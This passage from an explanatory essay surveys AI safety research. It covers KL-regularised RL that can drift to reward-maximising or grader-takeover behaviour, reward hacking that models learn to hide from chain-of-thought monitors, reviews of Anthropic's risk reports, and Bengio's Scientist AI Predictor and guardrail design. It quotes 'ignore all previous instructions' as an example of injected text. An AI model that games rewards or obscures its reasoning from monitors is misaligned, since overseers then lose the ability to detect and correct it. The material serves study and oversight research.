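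If the twin needs Δ extra bits, it keeps at least 2^−Δ times the original's weight. When E happens, the imitator still gives the reward-maximising behaviour roughly that much probability, so an RL agent can switch to it by adding about Δ bits to its divergence from the imitator. The switch adds this amount only once, however long the agent continues the behaviour. If Δ were 20, the imitator would give the behaviour a probability of about one in a million, and the switch would add about 14 nats.

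Δ is small when both the goal and the event are easy to describe. "Add up the rewards" is a very short description of a goal, and "the first message dated 2031" is a short description of an event that no text written in 2026 can have recorded. With more training data, some of these simple events are no longer new, but the complexity of the simplest one still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. If taking over the grader is the only way to get near-maximal reward, a moderate KL limit may permit it even when the people in the data would never have done it.

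The theorem shows that such behaviour fits within the limit, but not that training would find it, and nobody can run an imitator that considers every program. So the researchers also tried a real model.

In one experiment, an RL agent played a teacher in a written conversation, and the base version of the language model Mixtral 8x7B played the student. The agent earned up to 1 point for each student reply, depending on how positive a separate program rated the reply. Conversations lasted 256 tokens. The agent started from the same Mixtral base model, and its design prevented it from exceeding a total KL budget of 10 or 20 nats per conversation.

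With a budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and its empty reply counted as neutral and earned half a point. Silence takes few tokens, so the agent could collect many half points, and it switched from double to single line spacing to fit in more. It used most of its budget in the first few turns, and staying silent after that used almost none of it. With a budget of 10 nats, the agent used nearly all of it moving toward silence, with moderate success.

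GPT-3.5 Turbo rated the base model's teacher above the 20-nat agent in 88.7% of transcript comparisons and above the 10-nat agent in 84.7%. In longer conversations, empty replies were about as frequent from the 10-nat agent and more frequent from the 20-nat agent. For that reason, Cohen and colleagues want developers to limit the total divergence over a conversation rather than the average per token.

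A budget of 10 nats lets the agent regularly do something the base model would do in only about one in 22,000 conversations. The researchers doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps answering a student with silence. If they are right, the agent's behavior differs more from that of real people than from that of the base model, as the theorem predicts.

A rude teacher is much less serious than a catastrophe, and the experiment leaves part of the theory untested. According to the theory, reward-maximising behaviour is simple because a short program can describe it as a search for reward, but silence is simple for a more ordinary reason. There is also some evidence that RL has affected safety less in practice than one might fear from the theorem. Google DeepMind's interpretability team was surprised to find that most safety-relevant properties of Gemini seemed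 to come from pretraining combined with fine-tuning on example answers, not from RL. The team warns against extending this finding to other models or to later versions of Gemini.

Cohen and colleagues propose a remedy that requires a different base model. Their pessimistic imitator keeps a set of the most plausible hypotheses about how people act and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. If three hypotheses put an action at 2%, 1% and 0%, it gets 0%. The probabilities then add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the chance that the system stops and asks a person for help. As long as the true description of people is in the set, a KL limit measured from this imitator is at least as strict as the same limit measured from the people. That would be a proper guarantee under a stated assumption. Requests for help also become rare over time.

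But the pessimistic imitator, like the Bayesian one, is impossible to compute, and nobody has found a good approximation. The researchers say that no leading language model was trained in a way that reflects the idea. They also accept that staying this close to human behaviour would limit how far a system could surpass people.

### Training against the evidence

A developer that can't bound a model's behaviour in advance can still monitor the model as it runs. Current models write out their reasoning before they act, and *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025) found that a second model could detect reward hacking far better by reading that reasoning than by looking at actions and outputs alone. But if the reasoning itself affects the reward, training can produce a model that still hacks the reward and no longer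 reveals this in its reasoning.

Google saw this happen by accident in a training run described in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), where a penalty for taking shortcuts also affected the model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the figures from Google's safety report. Words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of hacking in the solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of hacks the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4% over the run. If the number of hacks also rose by 26%, the number of unmentioned hacks roughly quadrupled.

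The run was small and did not contribute to any released model. In a comparable run where the penalty was computed without access to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning its hacks about as often as before, so the penalty was probably why the model stopped mentioning them in the first run. A developer who had judged progress by the reasoning alone would have thought the model was improving.

Google now avoids training against its monitors, but developers can still do so by accident. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that a technical error exposed about 8% of written reasoning to the reward function during Claude Mythos's training. The same error had affected two earlier models before anyone noticed. Even hiding the reasoning from the reward function may not be enough. In the toy experiments of *Optimizing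 The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT*, researchers penalised models only when the final answer admitted to a form of cheating, and the admission disappeared from the reasoning too.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models before release. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) concludes that several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. It also states that developers cannot yet guarantee their agents will always behave as intended.

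### What outside reviewers make of it

Anthropic has published the most detailed argument that its models are safe enough to use, and has let outsiders examine it. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) put the risk that the models' own actions would contribute substantially to a catastrophe at "very low, but not fully negligible". The company's August 2026 report rated the risk from misalignment as low.

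METR reviewed that rating in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Its best guess is that the rating was right for the models Anthropic had in July, mainly because they were not capable enough to do catastrophic harm, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. METR calls the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and isn't confident that the report's methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version made METR think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggests.

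The review was fairly light, since Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted what they wrote, but did neither. METR's evaluators had much more access for a later review of the risk from models that automate AI research. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), they again agree that catastrophic risk was low, but think it plausible that the July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

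### Evidence in layers

An obvious reply is that hardly anything people use comes with a proof. Aviation regulators want catastrophic failures of an airliner's systems to be rarer than about one in a billion flight hours. A billion hours is more than 100,000 years, too long for test flights, so engineers test the parts, work out how failures could combine, duplicate the critical systems and investigate every accident. For software, aviation standards prescribe how carefully developers must write and check the code, rather than setting a failure probability. Drug regulators approve medicines after trials on a few thousand patients. By the 3/n rule, trials of that size can't exclude a side effect that harms one patient in 10,000, and regulators keep collecting reports after approval.

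Anthropic makes this kind of case in its misalignment argument, which has eight main claims. Among them are that the models probably lack strong covert capabilities, that severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably limit the damage from narrower kinds of misalignment. The claim about unnoticed misalignment has four supports: experience with earlier models, exercises in which researchers deliberately trained models badly, an examination of the actual training, and direct tests of alignment. Anthropic rates two of these as making such misalignment only "somewhat unlikely".

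Several weak checks can together provide strong evidence if they fail independently. Four such checks that each miss a dangerous model 10% of the time would all miss it once in 10,000 times. But evaluation awareness could make them fail together. If there is a 5% chance that the model recognises tests well enough to defeat every check, the chance that all four miss it is at least 5%. Experience with earlier models may share this weakness, because it is reassuring only if Anthropic would have noticed their problems, and Anthropic looked for them partly with the same sorts of test.

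Engineers and regulators in other fields have advantages in testing that AI developers lack. A wing doesn't bend differently because it is on a test rig, and engineers can use physics to predict from a result at one load how it will behave at another. A bad drug harms people a few at a time, so regulators can usually withdraw it before the harm becomes catastrophic. Layered evidence works well when failures are recoverable and their causes are reasonably independent.

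The reply is probably good enough for the models of July 2026, since even METR agrees that the risk was low. But METR agrees mostly because the models' abilities are limited, and those limits are the safeguard developers are working hardest to remove. A guarantee would also rest on assumptions, so starting again with Bengio's alternative is worthwhile only if people can check its assumptions more easily than Anthropic's eight claims.

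## Scientist AI: a predictor trained to estimate what is true

Bengio wants to build a network that estimates how probable statements are and is not trained to imitate or please people. In his interview with 80,000 Hours, he said that training a system to be honest requires changing only the training objective and how developers process the data. Those two changes make up most of the design and are also its least finished parts.

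### From two networks to a Predictor and an Explainer

In their February 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues split Scientist AI into two parts. A world model would generate theories about what caused the data. An inference machine would take a question X and a possible answer Y, and return the probability of Y given X.

Bengio and colleagues separated the world model from the inference machine because the rules of a domain can be far simpler than the skill of answering questions about it. The rules of Go fit on a page of code, but playing well takes a large network. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, surpassed the best human players because it could practise on games generated from the rules. Human games alone would have taught it to play like a human expert. A good world model could likewise give the inference machine unlimited practice. But programmers gave AlphaGo the rules, whereas Scientist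 AI would have to learn them, and Bengio and colleagues accept that this kind of AI has generally done less well when it had to learn its world model.

The world model would keep multiple theories and weight each by its prior times the probability of the data under that theory. The prior halves with every extra bit needed to describe the theory. The inference machine would average the theories' predictions using these weights. Suppose two theories are equally simple and fit the data equally well, but one predicts a 40% chance that an experiment will cause an explosion and the other predicts a 0% chance. The averaged answer is 20%. With ordinary training, a network could learn either theory, and if it learned the second, it would output 0%.

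LawZero announced the second paper in *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) on 2 July 2026. The first paper has no equations, while the second is mostly definitions, requirements and proofs. The second also rearranges the system so that an Explainer proposes statements that might account for the data and the Predictor estimates how probable they are. A non-technical overview from LawZero describes this as a generator held accountable by a neutral estimator. Ordinary code around the two controls what is released and can withhold an answer that looks dangerous.

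### Turning text into records

The Predictor works with statements, which are sentences that are either true or false. "It rains in Montreal on January 1st, 2030" is a statement, even though nobody knows yet whether it is true. "Hello!" is not a statement, but "Yoshua said 'Hello!'" is. Contextualization rewrites all the training data as statements and labels each one as a factual observation or a communication act. A factual observation is a direct measurement, the output of a program that was run, or a proved result. A communication act records that somebody said something, along with who, where and when.

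Anything that doesn't clearly qualify as a factual observation is recorded as a communication act. For example, the Flat Earth Society claims in its FAQ that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward at 9.8 m/s². The training data would record that the society stated this in 2025, which is true. The Predictor would have to infer whether the claim itself is true, and should give it a tiny probability because it conflicts with most of the other data.

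To address the worry about imitation, the design would enter a novel about a scheming AI into the data as a fact about what a novelist wrote. LawZero argues that the Predictor then has no incentive to behave like the characters it learns about. It also argues that "ignore all previous instructions" should have little effect on the Predictor, which would treat those words only as something somebody wrote.

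The Predictor still has to learn how people write, because it has to estimate how probable each communication act is. Bengio and colleagues argue that ordinary next-token probabilities can, in principle, be recovered by asking the Predictor how probable it is that the text continues with each possible token. They therefore argue that contextualization loses none of a language model's expressive power, though they have not tested this. Anyone could also use this method to get the Predictor to imitate a person.

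Bengio and colleagues list what contextualization must achieve but give no algorithm for it. This is a big gap because the leading language models learn from trillions of tokens of text, which no team of people could sort by hand. A language model is the obvious tool for sorting them, but its mistakes would become part of the new system's data.

Someone also has to judge which well-established findings count as facts. LawZero gives "smoking increases the risk of lung cancer" as an example of a factual statement, and the 2026 paper gives "The Earth orbits the Sun". Neither is a measurement, a program's output or a proof, and elsewhere the paper classes scientific theories as communication acts when people communicate them.

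If a false claim is recorded as fact, later evidence can't correct the error. Training treats every factual record as true, so the exact posterior gives the claim a probability of 1. If the claim is recorded only as something somebody said, other evidence can still outweigh it. Bengio and colleagues expect such errors to be rare, and recommend checking data quality and abstaining more readily when safety is at stake.

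### A target nobody can compute

Given a context x and a statement y, the Predictor returns a number Q(y | x). The Predictor keeps no memory between queries, so its answer depends only on the query in front of it. The number it should return is the Bayesian posterior,

P_n(y | x) = P_0(y | x, D_n)

where P_0 is the prior and D_n is the set of n contextualized records. The posterior can be wrong if the data is thin or the prior is bad. Bengio and colleagues call it honest because it depends on the prior, the data and the query, and on nothing that the answer might bring about.

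Cohen and colleagues described twin programs that predict people well until some event and then behave differently. Scientist AI faces the same problem because a theory of the world can also have such a twin. The 2026 paper therefore requires every future event to follow a mechanism that already operates in the past. Read literally, this still allows a mechanism that has the date among its inputs, so the prior against longer descriptions has to make such mechanisms less likely.

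The training objective, J, measures how far the Predictor is from the posterior:

J(P_n) = 0, and J(Q) > 0 for any other Q

The best possible answer under the next-token loss is the distribution of what people write. Under J, it is the probability of what is true, given the data. The paper states this as a requirement for J but does not give a formula that developers could run. They cannot directly compare the Predictor's answers with the posterior, because nobody can calculate it.

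The 2025 paper suggests getting around this with generative flow networks (GFlowNets). A GFlowNet learns to produce each hypothesis with probability proportional to a score. If the score is the prior times the likelihood, those probabilities are the posterior.

In the earlier example of the neighbour who says it rained, rain has a score of 0.27 and no rain has a score of 0.14, out of a total of 0.41. Adding up two scores is easy, but nobody can add up the scores of every theory of the world. A GFlowNet learns the total along the way. In its simplest form, the loss for a hypothesis h is

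loss(h) = (log Z + log q(h) − log score(h))²

where q(h) is the probability that the network gives to h, and Z is its current estimate of the total. The q(h) have to add up to 1, so the loss can be zero for both hypotheses only if Z is 0.41 and the network gives rain 66% and no rain 34%. Reinforcement learning with the same scores as rewards would teach a network to answer "rain" every time. The scores also come from a fixed prior and fixed data, so the network cannot improve them by changing anything in the world.

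GFlowNets have worked on small problems. In their 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues cite Deleu and others, who used them to sample causal models approximately in proportion to their posterior probability. But as of early 2025, researchers had tried this only on domain-specific theories short enough to be generated by a network much smaller than those in the leading AI systems. Bengio and colleagues leave open how far the method can scale.

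### The Explainer and the truth of what people say

The Predictor can answer a query in a single pass, but such quick answers may contradict one another. The Explainer improves them by proposing latent statements that bear on the query. Suppose someone asks whether a road will be icy tomorrow morning, and the quick answer is 0.1. The Explainer proposes the statement "the temperature falls below freezing overnight". The Predictor gives that a probability of 0.6, and gives ice a probability of 0.5 if it freezes and 0.02 if it doesn't. The averaged answer is

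0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.02 ≈ 0.31

In practice, the system would sample several sets of statements and average the results. It could also show the statements to the user as an explanation. If the Predictor were perfectly consistent, averaging over any latent statement would give the same number as asking it directly. The difference between 0.1 and 0.31 is a sign of inconsistency, which training is supposed to remove.

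The Explainer learns which latent statements to propose, but whenever a query involves somebody asserting x, those statements must include "x is true". Every assertion in the data therefore also trains the Predictor to estimate whether the assertion is true. Without this rule, a network could explain what people write by what other people write and never give x itself a probability.

To see what difference this makes, take the claim that a village bridge was built before 1700, and suppose that the prior odds are 1 to 1. A hundred web pages make the claim, but all of them copied it from one guidebook. The guidebook is three times as likely to make the claim if it is true as if it is false. A laboratory has also measured the tree rings in the bridge's timbers, and its result is 20 times as likely if the bridge is newer. It isn't conclusive, because builders may have replaced the timbers later.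 The posterior odds are

(1/1) × 3 × (1/20) = 0.15

which is a probability of 0.15/1.15, or about 0.13. The ninety-nine extra copies add nothing. A network that imitates these hundred pages and one laboratory report would complete "The bridge was built" with "before 1700" about 99% of the time.

The answer depends heavily on who copied whom. If the pages came from two independent guidebooks, the probability would be 0.31, and with three it would be 0.57. The example gives the number of sources and their reliability, but a real Predictor would have to infer both. The metadata should help, since it records who made each claim and when.

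### Subjects where nobody has measured the answer

Factual observations come mostly from mathematics, code and measurement. Writing about politics or psychology consists almost entirely of communication acts, so the Predictor's training data may rarely include a political claim marked as a fact. One might therefore doubt that factual syntax, the form in which users ask whether something is true, would mean the same thing in those fields.

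Bengio and colleagues reply that the rule about "x is true" trains the Predictor in every subject where people make claims. They also expect a claim's words to mean the same thing when somebody makes the claim and when the Predictor estimates whether it is true. Because the words are the same in both cases, a network can compress its data best with one shared representation. A different meaning would also have to fit paraphrases, translations, contradictions and measurements of the same thing.

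This argument needs two assumptions. One is that, with enough data, facts about the world will typically be central to the theories that best explain the data, because a single fact can explain what many people say in many places. The other is that the trained Predictor will interpret statements as their users intend, or at least stay uncertain where the meaning is ambiguous. Bengio and colleagues support both assumptions with informal arguments and leave experimental tests to future work.

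The first assumption could be true and still not help much. Suppose a partisan newspaper has a 95% chance of reporting that a tax cut created jobs if it did, and a 90% chance if it didn't. The likelihood ratio is about 1.06, so ten such newspapers independently reporting that it did would raise a 50% probability to only 63%. A network could explain most of their articles by inferring which party each newspaper supports. Each newspaper's allegiance is a fact about the world, so the assumption holds, but the network learns very little about whether the tax cut created jobs.

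If two groups of newspapers contradict each other, the theory that the first group is reliable may fit the articles exactly as well as the theory that the second group is. Choosing between them requires evidence from outside the dispute, such as employment statistics. So the Predictor would probably do best on political questions that are closely tied to measurements. On other political questions, it should stay near its prior, which would be honest but not very useful. Bengio and colleagues say that uncertainty or abstention is the right behaviour when the meaning of a factual statement is weakly tied to evidence.

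Nobody can directly observe whether some statements are true, such as a claim that a minister intended to mislead parliament. For these statements, the accuracy argument implies at most that, with enough computing power, the Predictor can determine whether the posterior lies in a given range, say between 0.6 and 0.8, because that is a mathematical question about the data and the prior. The paper does not claim that the system will converge on the truth about moral claims, and its guarantees apply only to claims that are determinately true or false.

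To test these assumptions, Bengio and colleagues suggest comparing the Predictor's answers to "x is true" and "somebody said x", checking that paraphrases and translations get the same probability, and looking for contradictions. These tests would detect gross errors, but they could miss a Predictor that had learned to treat "x is true" as "a careful expert would say x". Its probabilities would still match across paraphrases and translations, and it would produce few contradictions because experts try not to contradict themselves.

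### What the network represents and what it reports

The gap between what is true and what an expert would say is central to the problem of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), which Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu set out in a 2021 report. In their main example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault. A thief takes the diamond but makes the camera image still show it. The AI's internal model may represent the theft, but if people judged its answers during training only by what they could see, it may have learned to report what they would conclude from the image.

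Scientist AI removes part of the problem because no human raters grade the Predictor's answers. The Explainer also has to write out the latent statements behind an answer, and the Predictor's probabilities for those statements are used to calculate the final probability. If the stated reasons do not support the conclusion, the probabilities will be inconsistent, and J penalises inconsistency.

However, consistency does not determine what a statement refers to. "The diamond is in the vault" is a latent variable, and all the evidence about it comes from cameras and other sensors. In some theories that fit the data, the statement may track the diamond, and in others it may track what the camera shows. Even the exact posterior would have this problem. If it puts 70% of its weight on the first reading and 30% on the second, then after a theft that leaves the camera image unchanged, it gives a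 probability of about 0.3 that the diamond is still there. That's an acceptable answer, because a guard who hears it will go and look. The danger is a posterior, or a network approximating one, that puts nearly all its weight on the camera reading. The paper's assumption about meaning excludes this, so it has to hold in exactly the cases where people are fooled.

Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that they have not fully solved ELK. The network may represent things that the Explainer cannot put into words, and these might never appear in an answer. The researchers maintain that their safety theorem does not need a full solution. In a talk on the same design, *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio claims that such a system may withhold knowledge but will not lie. The concession about withholding is fair, but the claim that it will not lie is true only if its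 statements mean what users think they mean.

### Errors that the loss does not show

Exact inference is computationally infeasible. A problem with 300 yes-or-no latent variables has about 2 × 10^90 combinations, more than there are atoms in the observable universe, and the Predictor's data would involve far more variables than that. Bengio and colleagues' accuracy claims therefore apply only in the limit, with enough data and computing power. Short of that limit, they rely on safety margins and on abstaining when uncertainty is large.

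The Scientist AI researchers are most concerned about confident mistakes. They choose a tolerance, ρ, and count a failure whenever the Predictor's answer is within ρ/2 of certainty but the posterior probability is not within ρ. With ρ = 0.1, giving a statement 96% when the posterior is 85% would be a failure. They prove that the share of such failures among the queries users ask shrinks toward zero as training continues.

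The proof takes only a few lines because it assumes that the Predictor converges to the posterior on those queries, and a network that is almost always close to the posterior can't often be far from it. The proof does not address the harder question of whether training would converge, or show how long that would take. Even if training does converge, the Predictor may be overconfident on rare queries.

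A margin would help if developers knew how large the errors were. For example, if they knew that the Predictor was always within 0.02 of the posterior, they could keep the posterior probability of harm below 0.1 by allowing only actions for which the Predictor's answer is below 0.08. But measuring the error directly would require the posterior, which they cannot compute. The 2026 paper leaves an estimator of the error to future work.

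Such an error could stay hidden in a GFlowNet. Suppose there are three theories, with scores of 0.27, 0.14 and 0.41, and the network has never tried the third. It can reach zero loss on the first two by giving them probabilities of 66% and 34%, although the right answers are 33% and 17%, with the other half going to the third. The 2025 paper compares this to looking for all the mountains in the world with only an altimeter. It proposes giving the system every theory that scientists have already suggested, so that it at least does not overlook those.

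Bengio and colleagues reasonably argue that more computing power should make this kind of system more accurate, since it can keep generating its own practice examples, whereas the amount of human data limits an imitator. Human scientists also miss theories and still make useful predictions. But the argument gives no bound on the error after any particular amount of training, and a developer would need such a bound before relying on the Predictor for a guarantee.

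### Experiments

The 2026 paper reports no experiments. Its list of next steps includes empirical tests of contextualization and of the assumptions about meaning, and LawZero says in its summary that the assumptions would benefit from stress-testing.

Other researchers have added context to training data for different reasons. *JT-SAFE-V2* (2026) notes that raw text often omits when or where something happened, and adds structured information about the text's real-world context. The developers use this data in pretraining, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and say it makes the model's knowledge more reliable and its alignment training more stable. If so, this mildly supports adding context. But the project does not test Bengio's separation of facts from claims, and it keeps the training stages he wants to remove.

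A better test would use a subject that people have both written about and measured extensively, such as nutrition, and withhold the measurements from training. Researchers could train a Predictor on the contextualized claims and a language model of the same size on the original text, then see which better predicted the measurements. If the Predictor did no better at small scale, it might only have had too little data. If it did clearly better, that would be the first direct evidence that factual syntax works in a subject where the Predictor was trained only on what people say.

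## Scientist AI: the safety theorem and its assumptions

A developer who cannot measure the Predictor's errors might still show that those errors are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Bengio and his co-authors have tried this in two ways. In 2024 they bounded the harm an action could cause when nobody knows which theory of the world is right. In 2026 they bounded the probability that training produces a Predictor whose errors add up to serious harm.

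### Listening to the most worried expert

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) imagine a committee of experts whose theories all fit the data. One of them is right, but nobody knows which. Suppose 99 experts say an experiment is harmless and one says it will certainly cause an explosion. The average risk is 1%, but if the worried expert is right, the true risk is 100%. A guarantee therefore has to use the highest risk any expert predicts.

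Some theories are too far-fetched to deserve a veto, so a guardrail needs a rule for leaving them out. The main rule in the paper ranks theories by their probability given the data so far. It keeps a theory if that theory has at least a fraction α of the combined probability of itself and all the theories ranked above it. Suppose that

α < δ × P(true theory)

where P(true theory) is the prior. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true risk never exceeds the highest risk predicted by any theory the guardrail keeps. The observations do not have to be independent, which matters because an agent's actions affect what it observes next.

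The proof relies on the true theory having generated the data. The data can be misleading for a while, but the chance that the true theory's probability ever falls below δ times its prior is at most δ. With a prior of 1% and a δ of 5%, there is at least a 95% chance that the probability never falls below 0.05%. A guardrail with α just under 0.05% would then keep the true theory throughout.

The guarantee fails if the true theory has a prior of zero, and a tiny prior is also a problem. If the prior halves with every bit of description and the true theory takes 1,000 bits, its prior is about 10^−301, and α has to be smaller still. A theory of the whole world would surely take more bits than that. With α that small, the guardrail would have to take into account a vast number of strange theories, some of which predict disaster from almost anything.

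Bengio and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated slot machine with ten arms. Each arm has ten yes-or-no features, and its average payout is the number of its features that appear on a hidden list. The agent starts by treating 1,024 possible lists as equally likely and learns from the payouts. If a payout exceeds a threshold, the machine explodes and the episode ends, so the most profitable arms are also the most dangerous. The researchers ran 10,000 episodes of at most 25 pulls each.

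The guardrail rejected almost every arm when α was near zero, so there were few explosions and little reward. As α approached 1, it rejected few arms and explosions became frequent. At intermediate values, it performed much like a simpler guardrail that averages over the theories, sometimes better and sometimes worse. The true list has a prior of 1/1,024, so the theorem gives no assurance once α is above about 0.001, and the more useful settings were probably above that.

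Even a guardrail given the true list allowed many explosions when it was set to allow a 10% risk per pull. At that risk, the chance of at least one explosion in 25 pulls is 93%.

The cautious rule does have an advantage in cases like the diamond in the vault. One theory may predict when harm happens and another when the sensors record harm. As long as the sensors work, the two theories fit any data equally well. With a small enough α, the rule keeps both, so the guardrail can block the first attempt to tamper with the sensors if tampering is harmful under the first theory.

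These results assume that the guardrail can calculate the posterior exactly. A real guardrail would use a neural network's estimates, and Bengio and colleagues list as an open problem that an agent might learn to exploit errors in those estimates. The 2026 paper therefore examines what kinds of errors training is likely to produce.

### Training that ignores consequences

Research on AI systems that only answer questions, known as oracles, is older than today's language models. *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (2017) notes that even a perfectly confined oracle can affect the world through its answers. It assumes that the oracle already has the goal of escaping and looks for safe ways to use it, such as letting it choose only from a list of safe answers. Bengio wants to train a system that never acquires such a goal. He told 80,000 Hours that earlier researchers expected to train oracles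 by rewarding accurate predictions, which would favour making the world easier to predict, for example by killing everyone.

Consequence-invariance requires that training never favour a predictor because of what its predictions would cause. Training may penalise the Predictor for being wrong about the effects of an answer, but not for the effects themselves. Developers train it on a fixed dataset, and they may not choose between saved versions by how accurate each proved after release. They may, however, record what happened after release and include it in the data for a later training run. The rule restricts business decisions as well as code, since a company would break it by keeping whichever version its customers liked best.

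Bengio and colleagues also define the requirement mathematically, as a symmetry. Training must treat a Predictor and its relabelled version identically under any relabelling of future events that leaves the past and all prior probabilities unchanged. A Predictor is invariant if such relabellings leave its answers unchanged, and the researchers prove that the Bayesian posterior is invariant.

The paper illustrates this with a random walk. A marker starts at 0 on a number line and repeatedly moves one step left or right. Before each step, the system publishes the Predictor's probability that the marker will go right, and this forecast becomes the actual probability, within limits of 25% and 75%. Every forecast between those limits is therefore correct, so accuracy gives no reason to choose one over another. A Predictor with a hidden goal could use that freedom to steer the marker.

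Left and right are equally likely in the prior, so an invariant Predictor has to treat mirror-image positions alike:

forecast of a right step at z = 100% − forecast of a right step at −z

The table gives the forecasts that would steer the marker as strongly as possible toward +5 and toward 0.

| Marker's position | Forecast of a right step, steering toward +5 | Forecast of a right step, steering toward 0 |
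|---|---|---|
| −3 | 75% | 75% |
| 0 | 75% | 50% |
| +3 | 75% | 25% |
| +7 | 25% | 25% |

Steering toward +5 breaks the rule. If the forecast at −3 is 75%, the forecast at +3 must be 25% and the forecast at 0 must be 50%, so no invariant Predictor can bring the marker to +5 from every position. Steering toward 0 is allowed because 0 is its own mirror image.

An invariant Predictor could also push the marker toward +5 whenever it is to the right of 0 and toward −5 whenever it is to the left. The marker would then be drawn toward +5 or −5 with equal probability, so the symmetry leaves +5 to chance but does not rule it out. More symmetry gives more protection. In a second example, the positions form a circle and a random shift moves the marker after deployment. All positions are then equivalent, so an invariant Predictor cannot steer toward any particular one.

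Real catastrophes may have few equally probable mirror images. For example, it is hard to think of one for a future in which an AI has persuaded its operators to switch off their monitoring. Bengio and colleagues say the strength of the protection depends on how many mirror images exist, but they do not analyse that number. They also require symmetry only of the training process, because a partly trained Predictor will almost certainly make lopsided errors. The symmetry alone therefore gives limited protection outside toy examples. It is more useful for removing an obvious way that training could produce a Predictor that steers.

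### When the system withholds an answer

Although the Predictor's training ignores consequences, the code around it checks for a specified harm before releasing an answer. The code queries the Predictor for the probability of that harm if the answer is released and if it is withheld, then withholds the answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm by at least a set threshold. If the probability of harm is 0.1% without the answer and 0.2% with it, the log-odds rise by about 0.69, so a guardrail with a threshold of 0.1 would block the answer.

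The same check works on another AI's actions. In Lu and Bengio's example, an agent proposes to deploy a software patch, and the Predictor would assess it first. Designers describe the harm in ordinary language and do not need a formal definition. If the description has several readings, the Predictor should give weight to each, so a dangerous reading makes the guardrail more likely to block the action.

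This design assumes that withholding an answer is the safe option. That is usually true for a question about explosives, but a mental-health chatbot that goes silent in a crisis could do more harm than one that gives a mediocre answer.

Small risks also add up across answers. If each of 100 answers raises the log-odds of harm by 0.09, a threshold of 0.1 per answer allows all of them. Together they could raise the log-odds by 9, which multiplies the odds by about 8,000 and turns a risk of one in a million into 0.8%. Bengio and colleagues suggest dividing a total risk budget among the answers, but leave the details to future work.

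### Predictions that make themselves true

Some forecasts change the outcome they predict, which is called performative prediction. Bengio's example in the 80,000 Hours interview is a system that people trust so much that they vote for whichever candidate it predicts will win. Suppose a candidate's supporters stay at home if the system gives her less than a 50% chance, so her real chance is 20%. If it gives her 50% or more, they turn out and her chance is 80%. A published forecast of either 20% or 80% would be correct.

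A published forecast q is consistent if

q = Q(event | the system publishes q)

where Q is the Predictor's probability. Developers train the Predictor to answer questions of this form, so it estimates the effect of publishing each number without having to choose one. If several forecasts are consistent, the surrounding code chooses between them by explicit rules that people can audit. It might choose the one with the lowest predicted harm.

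Sometimes no forecast is consistent. Suppose drivers avoid a road when the forecast chance of a traffic jam is 50% or more, which lowers the real chance to 10%, and crowd onto it otherwise, which raises the real chance to 90%. The code can then publish the forecast closest to being consistent. Here that forecast is near 50%, which is still wrong by about 40 percentage points.

In the election example, choosing between the forecasts largely decides who wins. Hardly anyone would want a forecasting service to make that choice, even by a published rule, so withholding the forecast would be better. Still, a choice made in code that people can read is safer than one made inside a network in a way nobody can inspect.

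### The theorem

Theorem 5.26, the main result of the 2026 paper, is about which Predictors training is likely to produce. Training is partly random because it depends on the network's starting weights and the order of the data. The researchers call a Predictor dangerous if using it behind the guardrail would raise the log-odds of a chosen harm by more than a set amount, compared with withholding every answer. They calculate that increase with the Bayesian posterior because the true probabilities are unknown.

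The theorem sorts Predictors into narrow bands by their loss. All the Predictors in a band are about equally far from the posterior, but their errors differ, and only some sets of errors lead to the harm. Two quantities then determine the bound:

- R_shell is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band among networks with random starting weights.
- C_bad is a limit on how many times larger training can make the dangerous share of any band, at any point in training.

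The theorem states that

P(training has produced a dangerous Predictor) ≤ C_bad × R_shell

Suppose at most one in a trillion of the random networks in any band is dangerous, and training multiplies this share by at most C_bad = 1,000. The probability of a dangerous Predictor is then at most 1,000 × 10^−12 = 10^−9, or one in a billion. If C_bad is instead 10^12, the bound is 1, which gives no protection because every probability is at most 1. These values are invented, because nobody has measured either quantity.

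The proof is short. In each band, the dangerous share after training is at most C_bad times the share before training, which is at most R_shell. Averaging over the bands gives the result.

Bengio told 80,000 Hours that the guarantee protects against anything a randomly initialised network could not do without incredible luck, and that not much evil can come from such a network. This makes R_shell sound smaller than the theorem justifies. Nearly all random networks predict badly, but the trained Predictor is in a band with low loss, and the random networks in that band are the extraordinarily rare ones that happen to predict about as well as it does. The argument that these networks are harmless therefore has to be that their errors rarely line up in a harmful way, not that they are incompetent.

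Bengio and colleagues argue this using the example of a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. Seriously harming 100 healthy users might require the guardrail to misjudge 100 replies to each of them, or 10,000 in total. If 1% of Predictors in a band make any given error, and the errors are independent, the share that makes all of them is 0.01^10,000 = 10^−20,000. They offer this as an illustration of scale and note that the theorem does not assume independence.

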